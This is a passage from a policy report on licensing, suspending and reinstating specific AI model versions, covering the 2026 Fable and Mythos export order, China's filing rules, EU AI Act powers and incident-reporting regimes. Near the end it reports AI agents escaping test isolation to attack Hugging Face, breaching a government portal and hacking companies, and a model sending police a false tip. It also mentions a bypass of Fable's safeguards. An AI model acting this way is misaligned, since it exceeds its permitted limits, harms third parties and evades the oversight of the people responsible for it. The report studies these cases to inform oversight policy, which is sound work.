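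Anthropic made these promises as a company, and they cover its future models as well as repairs to Fable. The settlement therefore looks more like conditions on a developer's licence than the reinstatement of one version.

### What customers lost

Public accounts describe the disruption but include few measurements of it. Fable had been available for only three days, which the research firm Gartner said limited the immediate impact on organizations. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8 or another Anthropic model.

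On 23 June, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech asked a federal court to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. It is a US company with employees in Canada and is not the Legion in Utah's prescription pilot. Its complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, alleged that each further day under the order disrupted its product and operations. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the claim.

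Cyber defenders outside the United States probably had a stronger complaint. They lost the models on 12 June under an order meant to keep a hacking tool from adversaries, even though allies were using it to find their own weaknesses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every organization on the list of 26 June was American.

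Some businesses whose software automatically adopts a developer's newest model might not have known they were using Fable until they lost access to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to check their aliases, routing rules and fallback settings for anything that still pointed to either model.

Anthropic now warns in the prospectus for its public share offering that government action could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

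### Set beside the Cruise suspension

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier permission | Cruise held permits that the law required | Anthropic needed no licence until the letter arrived |
| What the order named | The company's driverless permits | Two models |
| What carried on | Testing with a safety driver | Anthropic's other models |
| Trigger | Grounds in published rules: unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no published test for models |
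| Reasons | A written account of the collision and the missing video | Legal powers and a general risk, without technical findings |
| Hearing | Cruise could request one within days | None; Anthropic negotiated with officials |
| Way back | Correct the deficiencies and satisfy the DMV | No stated standard; Commerce dropped the requirement after 18 days |

The difference in the last row is smaller than it may look, because Cruise also had to find out what would satisfy the regulator. But it had a written list of the deficiencies.

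The first row matters most because Lutnick began requiring permission after the models were on sale, rather than withdrawing a permission Anthropic already had. He then restored access by removing the requirement. People close to Anthropic say the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Even if so, the approval had no legal form and Anthropic could not rely on it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

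The order was also cruder than the 737 MAX grounding, which made exceptions for flights in progress and for testing a repair. Lutnick's first letter barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, although some might have been able to help fix the problem. They had to wait two weeks for an exemption.

Naming only two models limited the damage, since businesses that used Opus 4.8 were unaffected. But the reported weakness was in Fable's safeguards, which the partners who lost Mythos had never relied on. A permit for each deployed system would have let the government suspend Fable alone. If the government was worried about the underlying model, though, it made sense to name both. A permit scheme therefore has to decide in advance how to classify variants of one model.

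### OpenAI's voluntary delay

While Fable was offline, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to hold back its next models, the GPT-5.6 series. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, it began a limited preview for around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The preview covered all three models in the series, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government names of proposed customers and received feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026),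 OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong entirely to the companies.

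The delay handled risk better than the order against Anthropic did, because nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet and testers could look for weaknesses while few people had access. But it was no more transparent. The government published no criteria for choosing customers or ending the preview, and because OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement, there was no order to challenge in court. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic turn down a request to withdraw Fable and receive an export-control order the same day.

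## Which laws let a regulator approve, restrict or withdraw an AI model today?

No country appears to issue permits for specific versions of an AI model. China comes closest, because a company must file a public generative AI service with the internet regulator before launch. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. Elsewhere, officials who wanted to stop an AI service have mostly used laws written for other purposes, covering privacy, online content or, in the case of Fable and Mythos, exports.

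### China's filing system

The duty to file comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) explains that Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize the public to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. These providers must also update the filing when its details change and cancel it when the service ends.

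A provider normally files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and, separately, its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). According to the Guangzhou industry bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration*, the provincial office passes the service filing to the central CAC, which publishes a number for each service that completes the process. If a company's app only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company registers the app through a separate procedure.

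"Filing" works much more like approval than notification. In November 2025 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reported that Mercedes-Benz's virtual assistant had passed a review by several national authorities and could now operate.

The security assessment follows a 2024 technical document. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes this document as setting the standard for Article 17. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* counts 31 risks in five categories, including threats to state power, discrimination, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

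The 2024 document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) made basic safety requirements for these services a national standard from 1 November 2025.

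The public register tends to name products or families of models. Sina's *Launch Imminent? Apple Intelligence Completes Generative AI Filing* (2026) lists seven phone services that completed filing in July 2026, including Apple Intelligence, AndesGPT and an assistant from Huawei. None of the names includes a version number. Mercedes-Benz's assistant has its own entry although it uses Douyin's Skylark model, so one model can support several filed services. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) mentions DeepSeek, a broad entry that could presumably cover several releases.

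An app must display the name and number of the filed model it uses, so a customer could trace a pharmacy's assistant back to Tern's filing, but not to the particular weights that produced the answer about ibuprofen.

### What happens when a Chinese service changes

China's 2022 rules on algorithms give a provider ten working days after a change to update its filed information. The 2024 safety document also tells providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important model update, but it does not define "important". A company can therefore retrain a model, decide the update was minor and continue under the same number.

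Few model updates seem to reach the public register. The CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing, September to October 2026* (2026) records 133 new services in those two months and only one change to an existing entry. By the end of October, 1,245 services had completed filing. Chinese developers surely made more than one model update in that period, although they may have reported some to provincial officials without the public entry changing.

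Apple had to make a further filing to extend its AI service to more devices. It filed the service for iPhones in July and completed another filing in November to cover iPads and laptops, according to Ifeng's *Apple Intelligence Adds Tablet and Laptop Scenarios to Its Filing* (2026). Similarly, California's rules for driverless cars require a manufacturer to get approval to add a new make of vehicle, but not for every software update.

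Checking each new version would add a lot of work. The register listed 346 services in March 2025, according to Xinhua, and 748 by the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It has grown by two-thirds since then.

### Removals and penalties in China

A provider that finds its service has produced illegal content must stop generating and transmitting that content and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. They can also revoke an algorithm filing that a company obtained with false documents.

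The best-known removals were made by an app store. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading store announced that it was taking down nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China. The apps could no longer reach customers through the store, but OpenAI's models were unaffected.

Officials have also suspended services directly. In June 2024, the internet office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, shut off an AI writing site's text generation for 15 days because the site had produced prohibited content. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July 2026. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal, so the number forced to close could be far smaller.

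Perez describes the Chinese rules as designed for information control, which explains why they apply to public services and why regulators usually act because of prohibited content. A company that used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory would not have to file it with the regulator.

### Withdrawal under the EU AI Act

In the EU, national authorities supervise AI systems, and the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models they are built on. If Tern-2 were on sale in Europe, a national authority could act against the pharmacy chain's assistant, but only the Commission could seek the withdrawal of Tern-2 itself.

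Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that suspects an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. If it does not, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. If the company does too little, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system on its national market. Once the EU has found a national measure justified, every member state must restrict the system.

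Under Article 82, if a high-risk system follows all the rules but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. Neither article includes a procedure for returning a withdrawn system to the market, but the company would presumably have to show that the system now complied.

These articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities can make little use of them yet against most high-risk systems because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 79 depends on a breach of the act, so an authority that acts sooner would mostly have to rely on other duties, such as the bans on certain practices that have applied since February 2025.

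The Commission's power over general-purpose models is closer to a version permit. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate the model before making a request, and it can settle a case by making the developer's promises binding.

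Article 93 lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate", but the act does not specify how serious a risk must be to justify withdrawal or what would allow the model back on the market. It also does not specify which later versions a withdrawal would cover, which depends partly on the EU's separate rules for modified models. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties that Article 93 helps enforce.

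Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each developer decides for itself whether its model's risks meet that description.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Powers like these are rare. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez examined, which include laws, technical standards and company policies, seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service or to make stopping possible. Two are the EU AI Act and China's Interim Measures, and the other five vary widely in what they cover.

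| Law | What must stop | Who can act | Ground | How the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | The service, or new user registrations | The provider or regulators | A major security threat, or a violation | Not stated |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The running system | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Not stated |
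| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The conduct that breaks the law | The science and technology minister | A breach found by investigation | When the operator corrects the breach |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The system | The developer, provider or responsible agency | A serious incident | Not stated, though the agency can require a reassessment |
| California's AI Transparency Act | One licensee's use of a system | The provider, with enforcement in court | The licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | Not stated |

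Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most clearly. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the state can order a suspension or recall when necessary. South Korea's older law is faster in theory, because an operator must comply with an emergency shutdown request unless it has good cause to refuse. But any of dozens of agencies could make the request, and none has a dedicated procedure for it.

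California's rule requires the provider of an AI system, rather than a regulator, to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label what it produces. The provider must do this within 96 hours of discovering the change. The revocation applies only to that customer, so everyone else can continue using the system.

Only the EU act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it runs. The EU act leaves this to private parties. A business must suspend a high-risk system it uses if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and the people who oversee the system must have a stop button or something similar, which no public official has the power to use. Article 93 of the EU act is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to a general-purpose model.

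The ratio of seven to forty depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address almost the same problem. Counting them as one would raise the share with a binding stop from 18 to 25 percent. More importantly, Perez left out general laws that happen to apply to AI, and those laws have produced some of the clearest examples of a government taking an AI service away from its users.

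### Privacy and content laws as suspension powers

Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia have each interrupted a well-known AI service without an AI licensing law.

| Service and regulator | Trigger | What stopped | Duration | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority | A data leak, no adequate legal basis for using personal data in training, and no age check | ChatGPT for users in Italy | Four weeks, 31 March to 28 April 2023 | Clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check |
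| DeepSeek's app, South Korea's privacy commission | Transfers of data to other companies and gaps in the privacy policy | New downloads | Ten weeks, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Changes to comply with Korean privacy law |
| Grok, Indonesia's communications ministry | Sexualized images of real people without their consent | Access to Grok | Three weeks, 10 January to 1 February 2026 | Written commitments from X, with a renewed block if it broke them |
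| Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator | Similar images, after two formal notices to the companies | Access to Grok | 12 days, 11 to 23 January 2026 | New safeguards, which the regulator checked |

European privacy law lets an authority temporarily ban a company from processing personal data. Italy's regulator used that power against OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT for everyone in the country. Two weeks later the regulator listed the changes OpenAI had to make, most of them by 30 April. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to restore ChatGPT two days before that deadline. It had until later in the year to introduce a fuller age verification system.

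The South Korean measure was much narrower. DeepSeek suspended downloads on the privacy commission's advice and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so a Korean company could run its own copy without sending data to DeepSeek.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to undress people in photographs. The Malaysian regulator had warned X and xAI twice and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. During the blocks, X announced limits on editing images of real people. Users could get around a national block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, so the pressure on the companies may have mattered more than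 the block.

All three services came back after changes to policies, data handling or safeguards around the model, and none of the regulators required retraining. Those changes suited the problems at hand but would work less well for an error in the weights. For example, a privacy regulator could stop Tern from misusing customers' medical details, but would have a much weaker claim to stop Tern-2 from giving bad advice about ibuprofen.

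These laws already exist, and officials know how to use them. But each was written for a different kind of harm, so a company cannot easily predict which fault will make it lose access to a market.

### The US executive order

No US federal statute lets a regulator approve or suspend AI models. The main US policy on new models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the export directive against Fable and Mythos.

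Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

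- a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered
- it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- it can work with the government to choose those partners

The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. It provides no power to extend the 30-day period and no penalty for a developer that releases a model after officials object. The government also grants nothing under the framework that it could later suspend.

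That disclaimer covers only section 3, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement on Fable and Mythos under export law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's actions a stark contradiction of the executive order. They conflicted with the order's evident purpose, but its wording did not rule them out.

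The Center, a left-leaning think tank, reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center argues that the implicit threat of another export directive makes the framework voluntary "in name only". It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, adds two incentives to join the framework that don't depend on a threat. Because the test is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Early access for trusted partners also gives developers a commercial reason to join. Reddy thinks developers are unlikely to ignore the framework after the events of June.

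The pressure on developers is probably real, but it is a poor substitute for a permit. A developer that cooperates has no published conditions to rely on and no order to challenge, as was the case when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of internal and external controls, but Perez notes that it too contains nothing about halting a system.

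The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written about two years before the June directive, surveyed existing legal powers and concluded that a complete licensing system would need new legislation. It considered export controls among the most promising of these powers. But export controls generally don't cover software that its maker has published without restrictions, so they would be little use against a model whose weights anyone can download.

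### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on the most capable models, and neither creates a permit. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The state can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to report an incident, but it cannot order the developer to switch the model off.

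New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines such deception the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops that ban, which would have been the closest thing in either state to a condition on release.

In Texas, a state agency can suspend or revoke a person's licence to carry on a regulated activity if a court finds that they violated the state's 2025 AI law and the attorney general recommends the sanction. This penalises a licensed business that misuses AI, but the model stays available to others.

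California has also considered two stronger measures. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a powerful model and every derivative under their control. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that did not become law, would have required a companion chatbot to stop responding after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human had reviewed the conversation.

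Of the bills in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most computationally intensive models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and could not deploy a model until they had complied. However, the bill sets no score that a model must reach. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day.

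The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, deals with models already in use. According to Perez, the bill would require developers above certain computing power and revenue thresholds to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after an incident that meets the bill's definition.

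These measures would let the government restrict Tern-2's medical answers without taking away the furniture shop's assistant. The bill would also make developers preserve the weights and operating records so that investigators could examine the version that failed. The bill does not set an order for the measures or cover the servers and electricity supply that keep an AI agent running.

Neither bill has become law. The House sent the AI Kill Switch Act to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

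## What should trigger a suspension, and what should end it?

A version permit needs rules for both suspension and reinstatement, and existing AI laws offer little guidance on either. A single trigger for suspension would not be enough, because a grave accident or a broken safeguard calls for a decision within days, on incomplete evidence, while a gradual rise in ordinary failures appears only in statistics. The regulator should reinstate the permit only if the repaired model passes tests, since neither a developer's promise nor the passage of time shows that the fault is fixed.

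### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | Speed | Proof | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grave event | Days, but only after the harm | The event is usually clear; the model's part in it may not be | Blame the user or the deployer |
| A rate of incidents | Weeks to months | Needs good counts of both incidents and use | Record fewer incidents or count more sessions |
| A failed evaluation | Days, possibly before any harm | Strong if the regulator can repeat the test | Train the model on the test |
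| A safeguard failure | Hours to days | Easy to demonstrate; hard to judge how much danger it adds | Block the one known technique and nothing similar |
| False statements | Often months, until the truth comes out | Documents, and sometimes evidence of intent | Say as little as possible |
| Late reporting | As soon as the regulator learns of the incident | Easy if records show when the developer knew | Monitor less, so that discovery comes later |
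| Use outside the approved scope | Days, once someone checks | Easy if the permit defines the scope | Apply for a very broad scope |

A single grave event is the easiest trigger to defend in public, but the law has to define "grave". California's SB 53 uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a security breach could affect 10,000 people and still fall below that threshold. The harm to the customers whom Tern-2's advice about ibuprofen put in hospital would also fall far below it. EU rules on computer failures at financial firms use lower thresholds and more varied measures, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours.

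Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation rules on ten documented incidents. The rules worked reliably for sudden, severe events but were less reliable for harms that build up over time. At the peak of the Grok scandal, the chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might rate as only moderate harm. The rules caught the case because they grouped incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no provision for grouping incidents this way, and the EU AI Act has no working method for it.

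Under both laws, officials must also mostly wait for harm to occur. Gomez and colleagues would have them act earlier in a few cases, such as when a model helps someone build a biological weapon or when its weights leave the developer's control. Their conditions are that there is little time to intervene, that severe and irreversible harm is likely, and that nobody can see both the danger and its results. The bypass of Fable's safeguards probably does not meet the second condition, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same thing.

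A failed evaluation can also come before any harm, and the developer can check the result. But a narrow failure may be due to chance. Suppose a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of 1,000 random questions, as in China's safety test. A model whose answers are acceptable 91 percent of the time would fail about one such test in eight. The regulator should therefore repeat a borderline test with new questions before acting on it.

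False statements and late reports are evidence about the company, so they should count against all its permits. Regulators also need to choose carefully when the reporting period starts. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the reporting period started at discovery, this would count as a short delay, even though the police had had the tip since July. A developer that barely monitored its models might never miss such a deadline, so the permit would also have to require monitoring.

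Use outside the approved scope is simpler to handle. If a pharmacy chain uses Tern-2 to give medical advice, which its permit excludes, the regulator can stop that use and let the approved uses continue.

### How many incidents are too many?

Suppose the regulator accepts 2 serious incidents per 10 million sessions, where a session is one conversation. At that rate, Tern-2 would average 10 incidents a month over 50 million monthly sessions, though the actual count will vary by chance. If incidents are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k incidents when m are expected: P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!. The sum of these probabilities for every count at or above a threshold is the chance that the regulator would act in a given month.

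| | 50 million sessions a month | 5 million sessions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents at the accepted rate | 10 | 1 |
| Regulator acts at | 18 or more | 4 or more |
| False alarm in any one month | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| At least one false alarm in a year | 16% | 21% |
| Chance of catching a doubled rate in any one month | 70% | 14% |
| Average wait to catch a doubled rate | 1.4 months | 7 months |

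Even the heavily used model has a 16 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. With 20 such models on the market, about three a year would exceed the threshold by chance. A high count should therefore trigger an investigation rather than an automatic suspension.

For the little-used model, the incident count is a poor trigger at any threshold. If the regulator acted at 3 incidents instead of 4, it would catch a doubled rate in 32 percent of months, but a model with an acceptable rate would have a 63 percent chance of a false alarm within a year. At a threshold of 4, the incident rate would have to rise fivefold before the regulator caught it about as often as it catches a doubling in the heavily used model.

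Waiting for more data does not help much if developers replace versions quickly. The little-used model takes ten months to accumulate as many sessions as the other does in one. If it is on sale for only six months, a doubled rate has a 40 percent chance of never setting off the alarm. An empty record does not show that a model is safe either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classes a system with no recorded incidents as having "absence of evidence", because harm may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

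For little-used models, then, the regulator would have to rely mainly on evaluations, close calls and single grave events. That matters because a model with few users can still be used where the stakes are high, such as in a hospital's intensive care unit.

All of this also assumes that the counts reflect how dangerous a model is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts also depend on how much people use a system and how readily they report problems. If news coverage led twice as many victims to complain about Tern-2, the heavily used model, it would cross the threshold in 70 percent of months without becoming any more dangerous.

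The unit of counting matters just as much. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because a few described large groups of users. A permit would have to define "serious incident" and "session" before anyone started counting, and an auditor would have to check both counts.

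Monthly totals are also a crude way to use the data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies sequential tests to individual reports to find groups that a system harms more than others. These tests allow repeated checks as reports arrive without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. A regulator could use a similar test on a model's incident rate and might catch a large increase before the end of the month. The regulator would still learn little from one or two incidents.

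For harms that never fall to zero, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. Banks act when losses change unusually rather than whenever any fraud occurs.

### Model, deployer or user?

After a trigger, the regulator has to find out what caused the failure. In the pharmacy case, it could ask Tern-2 the same questions about ibuprofen and warfarin, first without any instructions and then with the rival pharmacy's instructions, and then ask a different model using the first chain's instructions. If Tern-2 gives the dangerous answer every time, the version is at fault. If the answer appears only with the first chain's instructions, and the other model gives it too, the regulator should act against the chain. If only the combination of Tern-2 and those instructions produces the error, restricting the version's medical uses until the regulator knows more may be fairer than suspending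 it.

Misuse needs a separate test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST) and two US security agencies (NSA and CISA), defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. If an attacker planted the instructions, the resulting actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

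This distinction is useful for a permit, but it should not excuse every failure that begins with a malicious user, because developers know that people will try to get past safeguards. If Tern stated in its application that Tern-2 would block requests for help with poisoning someone, and a simple rewording gets past the block, the version no longer matches its description. But if a user spends weeks extracting information that is in any library, suspending the version would do little good.

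Officials have not settled how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists this as future work.

### Incident reporting in 2026

Most of these triggers depend on someone telling the regulator, and the events of 2026 suggest that regulators often learn late. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during testing began to communicate. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, a regulator with the power to suspend a version would not have known which one to suspend.

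*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two cases of slower disclosure. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

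US law would not clearly have required developers to report any of these. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours at the start of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta say no breakout has clearly met that definition. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

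In October a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also covers near misses, but it is voluntary. A bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

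The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about what that covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable and warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack qualifies, because it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of that attack but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

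Other countries have no common standard for reporting serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 27 provisions on the subject, with deadlines too different to compare. People also disagree about how many incidents should be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes arguments for reporting every incident, since small harms can add up, and the worry that authorities could not read all the reports.

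Several of the 2026 incidents happened in tests, not in products on sale. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use. Regulators should also treat such incidents as evidence when deciding whether to suspend a version's permit, since customers may face the same behaviour if the same weights are already on sale. If the version is not yet on sale, the incident should affect whether it gets a permit.

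### Does punishing disclosure discourage it?

The risk of losing a permit probably discourages candid reporting. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which explains what failed and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. If Tern could also lose its permit over a report, its lawyers would have another reason to advise silence.

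Several proposals try to make honest reporting less risky for developers. GovAI proposes piloting legal protection for early, candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests similar protection from liability, and a deposit that developers get back gradually if they take part in good faith. India's AI guidelines describe a national incident database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a separate agency as an important design decision. These ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have measured how much they change what AI developers report.

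Protection from fines would only partly remove the reason to hide a fault, because a suspension costs the developer sales even when it is not meant as a punishment. The regulator cannot promise to leave a dangerous model on sale just because its developer was honest, but it could promise to choose the narrowest measure that contains the danger, waive fines, and review a repair faster. Getting caught hiding a fault would also have to cost much more than reporting it. If hidden faults come to light one time in four, and reporting one would cost Tern $10 million in lost sales, Tern would report it out of self-interest alone only if getting caught cost more than $40 million.

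The regulator also needs sources that do not depend on the developer's honesty. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents partly from independent researchers, hacked companies and government evaluators. Deployers, doctors and customers should be able to report incidents directly to the regulator and name the version involved.

### Who stopped the systems that caused harm?

Even a prompt report achieves little if nobody can act on it. Perez provides the best available evidence on how often anyone acts. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, and used 80 to develop his method. He then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other 1,400 under fixed instructions. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

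He found no stop of any kind in 972 of those cases, or 80 percent. Of the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34, and automatic cutoffs worked in 32.

For the incidents in which nobody stopped the system, Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible. In 340 cases somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632 a stop was conceivable, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority in 506 cases, and the technology was missing in 126. A permit with a power of suspension could supply the missing authority in many of the 506 cases. It would not by itself make officials use their powers in cases like the 340.

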